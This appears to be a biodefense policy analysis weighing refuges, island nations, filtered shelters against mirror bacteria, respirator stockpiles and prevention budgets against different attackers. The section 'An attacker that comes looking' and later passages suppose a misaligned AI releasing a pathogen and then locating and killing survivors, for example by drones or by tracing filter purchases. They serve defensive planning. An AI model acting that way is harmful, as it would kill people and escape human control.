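For the disasters in between, the world already has accidental refuges. More than 100 peoples live largely without outside contact. American nuclear submarines typically carry over 100 people and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. There are also government bunkers and private shelters. A new refuge would add very little to the people, food and skills that survive.

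Beckstead thinks a refuge might still help in a few cases. A pandemic engineered to kill everyone might leave its occupants as the only survivors, though he thinks this very unlikely because somebody would have to make a special effort to infect isolated peoples. More plausibly, the occupants might be the only survivors able to restore an industrial society. In a famine, a secret and well-stocked refuge might escape the fighting over food. After a social collapse, it might contain the only group with food, tools and skills in one place, while other survivors were too scattered to cooperate. Even so, he guesses that ordinary biosecurity and better food preparations would do more good.

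His argument is convincing for threats that spread from person to person, because isolation protects even people without equipment. It is weaker for mirror bacteria, which he does not discuss. The 2026 National Academies workshop considered the risk that mirror bacteria would invade ecosystems. If they spread through soil and wildlife, they could reach isolated people without a human carrier, and submarine crews would eventually have to surface. The first of the five chances is therefore much higher for mirror bacteria.

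### Getting inside in time

A refuge that fills up only after a warning may admit people who are already infected. Keeping it permanently occupied avoids a last-minute rush, but crews need to be replaced, and each new crew could bring the disease in.

Suppose a refuge changes crews every T months, and an infection spreads for S months before anyone notices. If any crew that arrived during those S months would carry it in, the chance that the refuge is still clean at that point is 1 − S/T, or zero if S is greater than T. With yearly crew changes and three months of unnoticed spread, the chance is 75 percent. With monthly changes it is zero, and better filters would not help. If four refuges each changed crews once a year, in different seasons, about three would still be clean.

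Occupants must stay in a refuge until the danger passes. In 2015 most government and private shelters held no more than about a year of food, and Switzerland's communal bunkers held four and a half months. Either supply would have run out before most people could get a COVID-19 vaccine. With an environment-to-human threat, it might never be safe to leave, so the occupants would need a way to grow food and replace worn-out equipment.

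### Whole countries as refuges

An island nation avoids many of these problems, because its people already live there and have farms, hospitals and workshops. Boyd and Wilson (2019), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. They scored each from 0 to 1 in nine areas covering its location, population, resources and society. ScienceAlert reports that Australia came first with an average of 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.68 and Iceland with 0.64. No other country reached 0.50. According to the University of Otago, Australia led because it produces far more food and energy than it needs.

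A second version, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), used 14 published indices and kept the same top three, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58. The order seems fairly stable, but the scores measure how well a country could support itself more than whether it would keep a disease out. The 2019 ranking left out how quickly each country could close its borders and whether its residents wanted it to be a refuge.

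COVID-19 tested both abilities. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) examines China and Western Australia, neither of which is an island. These are the official totals up to January 18, 2022, with some other places for comparison:

| Place | Cases per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 0.39 |
| Western Australia | 49 | 0.34 |
| New Zealand | 307 | 1.1 |
| Australia as a whole | 5,590 | 10.6 |
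| Iceland | 13,724 | 12.1 |
| United States | 19,553 | 254.9 |

Geography helps a country keep a disease out, but its government also has to be willing and able to do so. Iceland ranked third as a refuge and still had 45 times as many recorded cases per person as New Zealand. China has land borders with 14 countries and was where the pandemic began, yet it suppressed one outbreak after another. Official figures miss many cases, and outside observers doubted China's death count, but the differences between countries are too large for undercounting to explain.

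Both places were what Baum and Adams call "open" refuges, which keep some contact with the outside. Western Australia, for example, kept exporting iron ore throughout. An open refuge can support other countries, but each arrival could bring in the disease. If one arrival in 10,000 gets through quarantine while infectious, the chance that no infectious person has entered is 90 percent after 1,000 arrivals and 37 percent after 10,000. When someone infectious does get through, the refuge has to stop any outbreak that follows.

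Western Australia's border stayed closed for 697 days, until March 2022, according to *Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19*. The more contagious Omicron variant had arrived in December 2021 and was already spreading, but by then most people had been able to get vaccinated. Baum and Adams reasonably count this as a success.

China did worse. A strict lockdown in Shanghai in spring 2022 caused food shortages. The government dropped its "Zero COVID" policy that December, and the virus infected about 90 percent of the mainland population. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that figure and reviews national estimates of 0.71 million to 1.87 million excess deaths, all from studies at high risk of bias. The highest estimate comes from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the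 Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The lowest comes from *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which used internet searches about funerals. It estimates that delaying the outbreak still saved a net 767,000 lives, because so few people had died in the previous three years.

Broader comparisons of countries give mixed results. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) covers 193 jurisdictions during 2020 and 2021. Islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. The five places that openly tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had slightly fewer deaths than normal, but one of them was China, whose large wave came after the data end. Islands that closed their borders for longer had fewer deaths, but the link weakened when the researchers accounted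 for government corruption. *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* found no significant fall in new cases after island countries closed their borders. Both results could be right, because closing a border does little if the virus is already inside.

Older evidence suggests how much time an island might gain. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* describes four South Pacific islands where strict border controls delayed the 1918–19 influenza by 3 to 30 months and lowered the death rate. A vaccine might be developed in 30 months, but not in three.

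A deadlier disease would give islanders a stronger reason to keep their border closed. But it could also disable the staff who run quarantine, and if it spread as easily as Omicron, perhaps only a refuge that admitted nobody would work. Islands would offer much less protection against mirror bacteria, since closing the border to travelers does not stop dust or birds from carrying them in.

### Filtered shelters for mirror bacteria

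Ulrik Horn, who started a company to make shelters, has designed one for this threat. It is an inflatable plastic room inside a garage or warehouse. Fans push air into the room through several filters in a row, which keeps it at positive pressure. The surrounding building keeps strong gusts from overcoming that pressure.

Horn, in *Last Line of Defense*, aims for "14-log" protection. Each log is a tenfold reduction, so this is a protection factor of 100 trillion, compared with the factor of 1,000 that Snyder-Beattie's team wants for improvised bedrooms. Horn gets there in three steps:

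1. The worst dust storms on record had about 10 million living microbes in each cubic meter of air. Horn assumes mirror bacteria are that common all year.
2. Four people would need somewhat less than 100,000 cubic meters of air a year, so the filters would face up to about 10¹² bacteria.
3. Horn assumes that a single bacterium could kill everyone inside. To keep the yearly chance of even one getting in to 1 percent, the filters can let through only 1 in 10¹⁴.

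Filters in series multiply each other's effect. If each one lets through 1 particle in 2,000, four would in theory reduce particles by a factor of 16 trillion, and five would easily exceed the target. But when Los Alamos National Laboratory tested filters in series against plutonium dust, the average reduction was 12 logs, or a factor of one trillion, and the worst was 10 logs. At 12 logs, an average of about one bacterium would enter Horn's shelter each year, giving a 63 percent yearly chance that at least one gets in. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic; if the outdoor air held a thousandth as many bacteria, the yearly chance at 12 logs would be 0.1 percent.

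The filters are probably the most reliable part. The shelter must get rid of up to 50 liters of waste a day without letting anything flow back. Horn considers entry and exit perhaps the most vulnerable step. The best protective suits Horn found have a protection factor of a little over 50,000, so somebody wearing one in air as contaminated as the design assumes would inhale roughly 300 bacteria an hour. Nobody knows how well people would cope with months or years inside. When Horn published the design, the first unit had not yet been built, and basic pressure tests were planned for early 2025.

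Horn expected a four-person unit to sell for $39,000, including the room, filters, water treatment and waste system. The materials for six people, including solar power, a year of food, a suit and decontamination equipment, add up to $46,400, or $7,733 per person. With four occupants, they would cost $11,000 per person. The often-quoted $10,000 is thus one person's share of the materials. At $46,400 per shelter, shelters for 130 million American households would cost about $6 trillion, instead of the $1.3 trillion calculated earlier from a price of $10,000. In the discussion of *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10 000*, Horn accepted that adding up materials does not show that shelters are cost-effective, since that also depends on the whole system's cost and how much it reduces the risk.

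A reader of Horn's post objected that mirror bacteria would mainly endanger ecosystems and food, which shelters would not protect. Horn agrees that shelters could only buy time while people elsewhere worked on making the outside livable. If nobody outside was left to do that work, the people in the shelters would have to do it.

### How many people could rebuild?

The number of survivors needed depends on what they are supposed to rebuild:

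| Aim | People | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the worst genetic problems at first | About 50 | Ecological studies |
| Stay genetically healthy for many generations | About 500 | Ecological studies |
| Found a population that eventually spreads | Fewer than 100 | Estimates for the first settlers of the Americas and Polynesia |
| Rebuild a technological society | More than 250,000 | Boyd and Wilson's cutoff for their ranking |

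The first two figures come from Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, which suggests 100 to 1,000 people for an island refuge. The third comes from Jason Matheny, whom Beckstead quotes. Matheny was drawing on the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a refuge for 100 people would greatly improve humanity's chances. The last is a judgment about which countries to study, and nobody has tested it as a minimum.

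Even the small numbers would be enough only with a suitable mix of people. Mount Weather, a US government bunker, was at first for men only, and submarine crews have been mostly male. Hanson adds that 100 people could not support industry and perhaps not even farming, so he would include real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, with their tools.

Recovery from 100 survivors would be very slow. At 1 percent growth a year, they would need about 1,800 years to reach 8 billion. New Zealand's 5 million people would need about 740 years, and they would already have engineers, doctors and a power grid.

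Horn therefore sees two thresholds. A few hundred shelters might save the species, and a much larger number might hold enough skilled people to preserve a modern society. Just above the first threshold, extra shelters add little to the chance of rebuilding. A planner with 300 shelters might do better to improve their supplies and choose their occupants carefully than to buy 300 more.

### An attacker that comes looking

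A pathogen can reach a refuge only through people, air, water, food or animals, so a refuge that blocks all of these is safe from it. But an AI that attacked with a pathogen could notice who was still alive and then use another weapon, such as drones, which filters would not stop.

Beckstead assumes that a runaway AI would have little trouble destroying any survivors. Turchin and Green are slightly more hopeful. They suggest that finding and killing small groups in remote places might not be worth the effort to a hostile AI if those groups posed no immediate threat, though it might later decide otherwise. Which view is right depends on what the AI has left after its attack, since it could spare some robots to search the Southern Ocean if it had millions but would have better uses for them if it had only a few.

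Distance makes a refuge harder to search but doesn't prevent a search. During the Second World War, Germany used remote islands as secret bases, and the Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen, in the far south of the Indian Ocean, to check whether Germans were hiding there.

Refuges are also hard to keep secret. The United States hid a bunker for Congress beneath a West Virginia resort until a journalist exposed it in the 1990s. An AI might find a refuge by tracing purchases of its filters or detecting the heat it gives off. Secrecy makes refuges harder to test, too.

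Having many refuges helps only for a while. Suppose an AI finds a fifth of the remaining refuges each year. Of 50 refuges, about five would still be hidden after 10 years, and the chance that any were still hidden after 30 years would be about 6 percent. Doubling the number to 100 would delay these outcomes by roughly three years. In practice, refuges might be found faster, because one supplier's records could reveal dozens.

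Survival is also worth less if the AI keeps power. The survivors' lives would still matter, but the survivors could not rebuild openly, and the AI's industry might eventually destroy where they lived. An AI that wanted to keep some people alive could do so without a refuge.

The best reason to build a refuge here is that the AI might fail. If it still depended on people when it attacked, it might shut down within months or years, and people hidden in the refuge could then come out and rebuild. The refuge would have to outlast the AI, so a year's food might not be enough. Keeping AI supply chains dependent on people would make such a refuge more useful.

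### Could refuges encourage recklessness?

People who feel protected may take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. Laboratory staff might be more willing to build mirror bacteria if they believed shelters could save humanity from a mistake. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that some people may go ahead because they believe the risks can be controlled. A state that sheltered its leaders might also worry less about blowback from its own weapons, and its rivals might suspect that it was preparing to use them.

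A refuge for a few hundred people chosen for their skills is unlikely to make scientists or generals more willing to risk a catastrophe, because each of them would almost certainly have no place in it and would lose family, country and career along with everyone else. This argument fails if the places go to the officials, laboratory heads and AI executives whose decisions create the danger, so a planner should keep those people off the list. Being open about a refuge's size and purpose would also reassure rivals, though it would mean giving up any secrecy.

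Refuges could also do harm by taking attention and money from prevention. Kalra and colleagues put prevention first because containment and defense may be impossible once a mirror organism exists, and they would treat resilience as a "constrained contingency." Horn agrees that most effort should go into prevention for now. A small refuge program fits that advice better than promising that shelters will make mirror life survivable.

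### How much refuges matter for each attacker

Refuges are almost useless against coercion. No government would refuse an attacker's demand because 600 people in sealed rooms would survive an attack, although a secure place where leaders can keep governing does help them refuse.

Refuges are a poor way to limit deaths in a mass-casualty attack. The materials to shelter one person cost $7,733, which could buy 773 respirators at $10 each. Border control on a large island is an exception because it can protect millions of people and is also useful in natural pandemics.

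Against a disabling attack, a country that can keep the disease out and its factories running is much more valuable than a bunker, because its people could resist and help others rebuild. Small refuges add little if the attacking AI can follow up, and somewhat more if it may break down before it finds them.

Refuges matter most when an attacker tries to cause extinction with a pathogen but would not pursue the survivors. The attacker could be a group that wants everyone dead, including its own members, or an AI that could not keep running without the people who maintain it. A few hundred survivors could then determine whether humanity continues. The accidental refuges might be enough against a disease that spreads from person to person, so the strongest case is for building filtered shelters against one that people catch from the environment.

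The materials for 100 of Horn's shelters would cost about $4.6 million and protect 600 people. Even if land, wells, staff and testing raised the cost 20-fold, to $93 million, that would be only about 6 percent of the price of 30 million respirators at $50 each. But 100 copies of an untested design could all fail for the same reason, so the first money should pay for people to live in a few of them for a year.

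## Dividing a budget when the attacker is unknown

A planner who does not know which attacker to expect can add up what a measure would do against each of them:

value = sum over attacker goals of (p × L × s) + D

For each goal, p is the chance of an attack, L is the loss if nobody prepares, and s is the share of that loss the measure would avert. D is the losses avoided because the measure deters some attacks. Dividing the measure's value by its cost gives its value per dollar.

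One very uncertain loss can still make up most of the total, but the planner has to estimate s separately for each goal and can remove a goal to see whether the answer changes.

### A worked example

All of these inputs are invented:

| Attacker's goal | Chance in a decade | Deaths without defenses | Share averted by protecting workers | Share averted by protecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
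| Coercion | 4% | 1 million | 10% | 30% |
| Mass casualties | 2% | 50 million | 20% | 50% |
| Disabling humanity | 0.5% | 5 billion | 20% | 20% |

Protecting workers costs $10 billion, the price given earlier for respirators for essential workers worldwide. Protecting everyone costs $80 billion, or $10 for each of 8 billion people.

The worker program is expected to save 4,000 + 200,000 + 5,000,000 lives, or about 520,000 per $1 billion. The population program is expected to save 12,000 + 500,000 + 5,000,000 lives, or about 69,000 per $1 billion.

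More than 90 percent of both totals comes from the disabling attack, the row with the least evidence behind it. Without that row, the worker program saves 20,400 lives per $1 billion and the population program 6,400. The worker program saves more lives per dollar with or without the row, so the planner can fund workers' respirators first without settling how likely an AI attack is. The row matters more for the size of the whole budget, because including it lowers the worker program's cost per life saved from about $49,000 to $1,900.

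The $80 billion program includes the workers, so a planner who has already equipped them should count only what the other $70 billion adds, which is 308,000 lives saved, or 4,400 per $1 billion. The figure is low because the example assumes that keeping services running prevents all the deaths that respirators can prevent in a disabling attack. If protecting everyone averted 30 percent of deaths in such an attack instead of 20, the extra $70 billion would save about 40,000 lives per $1 billion. A trial of how well ordinary households use respirators could change this estimate about ninefold.

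Deaths are a poor measure of the damage from coercion. In the earlier example, protecting workers cut the expected cost of refusing a demand from $200 billion to $60 billion. If the chance of facing such a demand in a decade is 4 percent, that protection is worth up to $5.6 billion, not counting any lives saved.

Deterrence, D, is the easiest term to misuse. If visible worker protection lowered the chance of a disabling attack from 0.5 to 0.45 percent, D would be 0.0005 × 5 billion × 0.8, or 2 million lives. The factor of 0.8 excludes the fifth of those lives that respirators would have saved anyway. Nobody could measure such a small change in the behavior of an attacker that has never appeared. A planner should report D on its own line and be suspicious of any measure that is worth buying only because of it.

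### Adding a refuge

The budget could also fund a refuge that holds 10,000 people and costs $1 billion. If everyone inside would otherwise die in a disabling attack, the refuge saves 0.005 × 10,000, or 50 expected lives. Per dollar, protecting workers saves about 10,000 times as many.

The refuge could do more per dollar to prevent extinction. Suppose a disabling attack has a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction. The $1 billion refuge alone would lower that to 9 percent, and the $10 billion worker protection program alone would lower it to 8 percent. The refuge would then reduce the risk by one percentage point per $1 billion, five times the worker program's 0.2 points.

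Choosing between the refuge and protecting workers requires a view on how much worse extinction is than the deaths it involves. Over the decade, $1 billion spent on the refuge lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 20,000, while $1 billion spent on protecting workers lowers it by 1 in 100,000. The two are equally good if extinction counts as an extra loss of about 13 billion lives, more than everyone alive today, on top of the deaths already counted. A planner who counts only living people should protect workers, and one who gives future generations equal weight should probably build the refuge.

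This changes if the attacker can reach survivors. If the refuge's chance of staying out of reach falls from 90 to 10 percent, as in the earlier refuge example, its gain drops from 1 point to 0.11. The worker program's 0.2 points per $1 billion is then better on extinction as well as on lives, so the program is the better choice however much weight future generations are given. On these numbers, the refuge needs at least an 18 percent chance of staying out of reach to match the worker program. This assumes that protecting workers is as useful as before, which is reasonable if people use the surviving industry to fight back. An AI strong enough to hunt down the workers too would make both measures less effective.

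The one-point gain is also the least certain number in the example. If accidental refuges such as submarines and remote islands would already provide most of the protection, a new refuge might add only a tenth of a point.

### An early estimate and its critics

Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie made an early attempt at this kind of comparison in 2017. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, they estimated the cost of saving one year of life as

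C ÷ (N × L × R)

where C is the cost of a program, N is the number of attacks expected in a century, L is the number of life-years each would destroy, and R is the share of the risk that the program removes.

They set C at $250 billion, roughly the cost of keeping the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards for a century. They assumed this spending would prevent 20 percent of the harm from ordinary attacks but only 1 percent of extinction risk, because anyone building an extinction weapon would probably design it to defeat medical treatment. They put the loss from extinction at about 10¹⁶ life-years, assuming that a population of 10 billion would otherwise survive for another 1.6 million years.

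They estimated the chance of extinction in three ways. The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 2 percent from an engineered pandemic and 0.05 percent from a natural one. The second started from the risk of pandemics caused by laboratory research and assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction, a figure they called somewhat arbitrary. The third extrapolated from past wars and terrorist attacks, among which events become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths.

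By all three methods, reducing extinction risk was at least 100 times more cost-effective than reducing ordinary attacks. But the ordinary attacks in the paper's cost table killed at most 100,000 people, so the comparison left out the large mass-casualty attacks that worry planners most. Putting the invented 50-million-death attack into the paper's formula gives about $2,500 per life-year. The paper's least favorable figure for extinction is $1,600 per life-year, so reducing extinction risk could be less than twice as cost-effective.

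Governments usually discount future benefits. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the survey method gave a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, below the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for health care. The other two methods gave at least $190,000.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the size of the future in these estimates. They treat surviving this century as if it secured all 1.6 million years, but humanity would face other dangers in this century and in every later one. If the total risk of extinction is 20 percent a century, humanity can expect about five centuries, including this one. That makes preventing extinction now worth about 5 × 10¹² life-years, 2,000 times less than the 2017 figure. These are the costs per life-year with his corrections:

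| Source of the extinction estimate | 2017 estimate | If total risk is 20% a century | If total risk is 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.125–$5 | $250–$1,000 | $13–$50 |
| Laboratory pandemics | $31–$1,600 | $60,000–$3.1 million | $3,000–$150,000 |
| Past wars and terrorism | $18–$50 | $35,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with those of the best global health charities, which save a life-year for roughly $50 to $200. Only the survey row at 1 percent is competitive with them, and that row has two problems. He used 0.5 percent as the survey's lower figure, where Millett and Snyder-Beattie used 0.05 percent, so both of his upper costs in the row should be 10 times as high. The $13 figure assumes a 2 percent risk from biology alone, which is more than the row's total risk of 1 percent.

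The main reply to Thorstad is that the danger may be temporary. If the total risk were 10 percent a century for three centuries and then fell to almost nothing, cutting this century's biological risk by 0.01 percentage points would reduce the total by 0.008 points, so about 80 percent of the benefit would last. Even a 10 percent chance that humanity becomes permanently safe would preserve about a tenth of the 2017 value. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), also rejects Thorstad's conclusion, but it defends an argument that starts from the possibility of a far larger future, with perhaps 10⁵² people.

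Thorstad is right that the 2017 figures are far too confident about the future. But his objection matters more for choosing between biodefense and malaria charities than for dividing a biodefense budget. Even if extinction risk is 20 percent a century, the future holds 5 × 10¹² life-years, or 100 billion lives of 50 years each, well above the 13 billion at which the refuge overtakes the worker program. The refuge decision depends mainly on whether future people count at all and whether the attacker could reach the survivors.

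### What real portfolios buy

Snyder-Beattie's team at Coefficient Giving has proposed a four-part plan: protective equipment, homes and workplaces that keep pathogens out, early detection, and the ability to develop drugs and vaccines once a threat is known. The team thinks the first three could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Respirators for US workers would cost up to half of that. Detection would cost up to $100 million a year and aim to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before it infected most of humanity. If infections doubled every three days, that would mean detecting it by the time about one person in a thousand had been infected.

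The team has also published a list of ten projects that need leaders. Five would help people survive an attack: respirator stockpiles in more countries, improvised cleanrooms, improvised respirators, cheap sensors to check whether the improvised equipment is working, and food stocks at least a quarter larger. Three are preventive: constant testing of the safeguards at AI developers and DNA suppliers, demonstrations for policymakers of what AI can do in biology, and laws against creating mirror life. The other two would raise awareness and recruit people to run projects.

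The team counts only about 160 people in the world who work full time on biological threats to human survival. If capable people are scarcer than money, value per dollar is the wrong measure for some of these projects. A $5 million project that needs one of the few people able to run it may take more away from the field's other work than a $50 million purchase that any procurement office could handle.

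According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND's August 2026 roadmap covers only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and focuses mostly on how to stop a release. The roadmap sorts attackers into six profiles, from a poorly equipped individual to a state with research close to America's. Limits on information and materials may stop lone attackers, while states are hard to block but easier to deter.

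The roadmap's nine measures are meant to overlap, so that one catches what another misses. They would manage access to dangerous information, make materials harder to get, look for signs of misuse and discourage attempts. RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. The roadmap's lead author, Steph Guerra, wants tiered access to biological data, so that legitimate scientists can still use the most sensitive data.

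Coefficient Giving's plan and RAND's roadmap therefore complement each other, since one mostly begins where the other stops. Neither says much about smaller coercive attacks. The four-part plan and the ten projects also leave out purpose-built refuges.

The US government spends most of its civilian preparedness money on medical products. ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness agency, planned to spend $3.2 billion in fiscal 2026 on research, development and procurement, compared with $485 million on operations, preparedness and emergency response. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* would change the mix:

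| Program | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA (develops drugs, vaccines and tests) | $1,050 million | $654 million |
| Project BioShield (buys them for specific threats) | $850 million | $725 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $1,000 million | $938 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $308 million | $308 million |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefense | $10 million | $327 million |

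The whole request is $3.3 billion, which ASPR says is $355 million less than in 2026. Congress rejected similar cuts the year before. But the administration began cutting many biodefense programs in 2025, according to Leader's Edge (2025).

CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare* reports that officials want $33.2 billion for BARDA over three years, about six times the $5.3 billion that funding at 2026 levels would provide. Agencies may overstate their own needs, but that probably doesn't explain all of a gap this large.

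In a five-year estimate, ASPR (2026) assigned about 65 percent of the need to emerging diseases and to products that work against several threats, so the stated plans are less tied to particular pathogens than critics sometimes suggest. But the plans still consist mainly of medical products, which may take months or years to arrive when a pathogen is new. Thirty million respirators at $50 each would cost $75 million a year over a 20-year life, or 7.5 percent of the stockpile's 2026 budget. Moving that small share of the budget to respirators would greatly increase what workers could do on the first day of an attack.

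Military spending does not fill the gap in defenses against coercion either. The Pentagon requested $1.6 billion for its chemical and biological defense program in 2026, but that program mainly protects troops. Local employers could be left to protect the civilian port and rail workers whom a coercive attacker might target.

### Attackers who adapt

The formula treats p and s as fixed, but attackers can switch methods as well as targets. RAND describes three kinds of biological attack that strain different defenses: a fast outbreak, a silent one like the Stealth scenario, and a saturating one, in which the pathogen persists in the environment.

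Suppose a mass-casualty attacker could attempt any of the three, and that respirators would halve the deaths from a fast attack while detection would halve those from a silent one. With invented death tolls in millions:

| Defenses | Fast | Silent | Saturating | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Detection only | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Respirators only | 25 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
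| Both | 25 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Respirators appear to save 25 million lives, but they save only 10 million if the attacker switches to the silent method. Detection alone saves nobody, because the attacker keeps using the fast method. Once respirators are in place, adding detection saves another 10 million. Further spending on either saves no more lives from this attacker until somebody pays for protection against the saturating attack, such as filtered rooms.

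Real attackers are less flexible than this. Switching methods requires new skills and equipment, which takes time and gives investigators more chances to notice. Aum Shinrikyo and Al Qaeda could not get even their first choice of biological weapon to work. If half of attackers adapted and half used the fast method regardless, respirators alone would save an average of 17.5 million lives. Planners should assume the most adaptation from a capable AI, quite a lot from a state and little from a lone attacker, though AI advice could make lone attackers more adaptable.

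The US stockpile shows how hard it can be for a defender to adapt. After the anthrax letters of 2001, annual biodefense funding rose from about $700 million to a peak of almost $8 billion in 2005. A congressional investigation reported in 2021 that nearly half of the stockpile's budget over the previous decade had gone to anthrax vaccine, though an attacker who knew about the vaccine could have chosen a different agent.

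*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of another RAND study, warns that biology now favors the attacker. Defenders' main advantage is better access to tools, money and knowledge, and that advantage may not last. This is a reason to prefer defenses that remain useful when an attacker changes pathogens, such as air filters.

Keeping some money in reserve also helps. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a multiyear trust fund for monitoring and testing, with emergency money released automatically. A similar reserve for filters and protective equipment would let the government respond to the attack that actually occurs.

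### Paying for prevention instead

Prevention lowers p, the chance of an attack, while most of the measures discussed so far reduce the losses after one. In the worked example, the three attacks together account for 26 million expected deaths. A $1 billion prevention program would therefore avert as many expected deaths as worker protection if it made every attack 2 percent less likely.

But few preventive measures work equally well against every attacker. Suppose $1 billion spent on screening DNA orders made mass-casualty attacks a fifth less likely and had no effect on attacks by states or AI. It would save 200,000 expected lives, less than half as many as $1 billion spent on protecting workers. If the disabling attack were left out of the table, screening would save about ten times as many expected lives as worker protection. The ranking also depends on whether screening would stop a misaligned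 AI, which might need to buy materials from the same suppliers but might instead control a laboratory.

Controls on materials have partly worked elsewhere. After a 2005 US law restricted sales of pseudoephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine, the number of domestic meth laboratories discovered fell by more than 65 percent within two years, but smugglers then supplied much of the market from abroad. Several measures in the RAND roadmap would likewise be less effective if the United States acted alone.

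Screening also has to keep up with what attackers might order. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous organisms will not be enough once new ones are easy to design, but still considers prevention a cheap policy with high returns. It is cheap for the government partly because companies and scientists bear much of the burden, in staff time and delayed research. A fair comparison with a respirator stockpile would include that burden. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) matches proposed safeguards to the steps of an AI-assisted attack, which can show which steps are covered by several proposals or by none.

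Diplomacy may be the most neglected way to prevent attacks by states. In 2017 the Biological Weapons Convention had a support staff of three and cost less than $1 million a year to administer, while the organization that enforces the chemical weapons ban had a budget of about $77 million. Increasing the convention's budget tenfold would still have cost far less than any stockpile, although a larger staff could not make a determined government comply.

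Specialists disagree about how to balance prevention with other defenses. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks most prevention is more likely to fall short than measures such as respirators, but would be among the best investments if it succeeded. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts ranked better surveillance and early warning as the most important need. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular attackers. The scenario began with an accidental release, which probably made detection look more useful and prevention less so.

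Prevention and response also reduce each other's value. If prevention halved the chance of every attack, the respirators would be expected to save half as many lives from attacks. But they would still help in natural pandemics and after accidents, which DNA screening and counterterrorism mostly would not prevent.

Timing is one reason to buy some protection now. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of RAND's measures would take more than four years to build, while a government could buy and store respirators much sooner. Mirror life is the main exception because the defenses against it are the least proven. Even Snyder-Beattie's team, which doubts most prevention, puts stopping its creation first.
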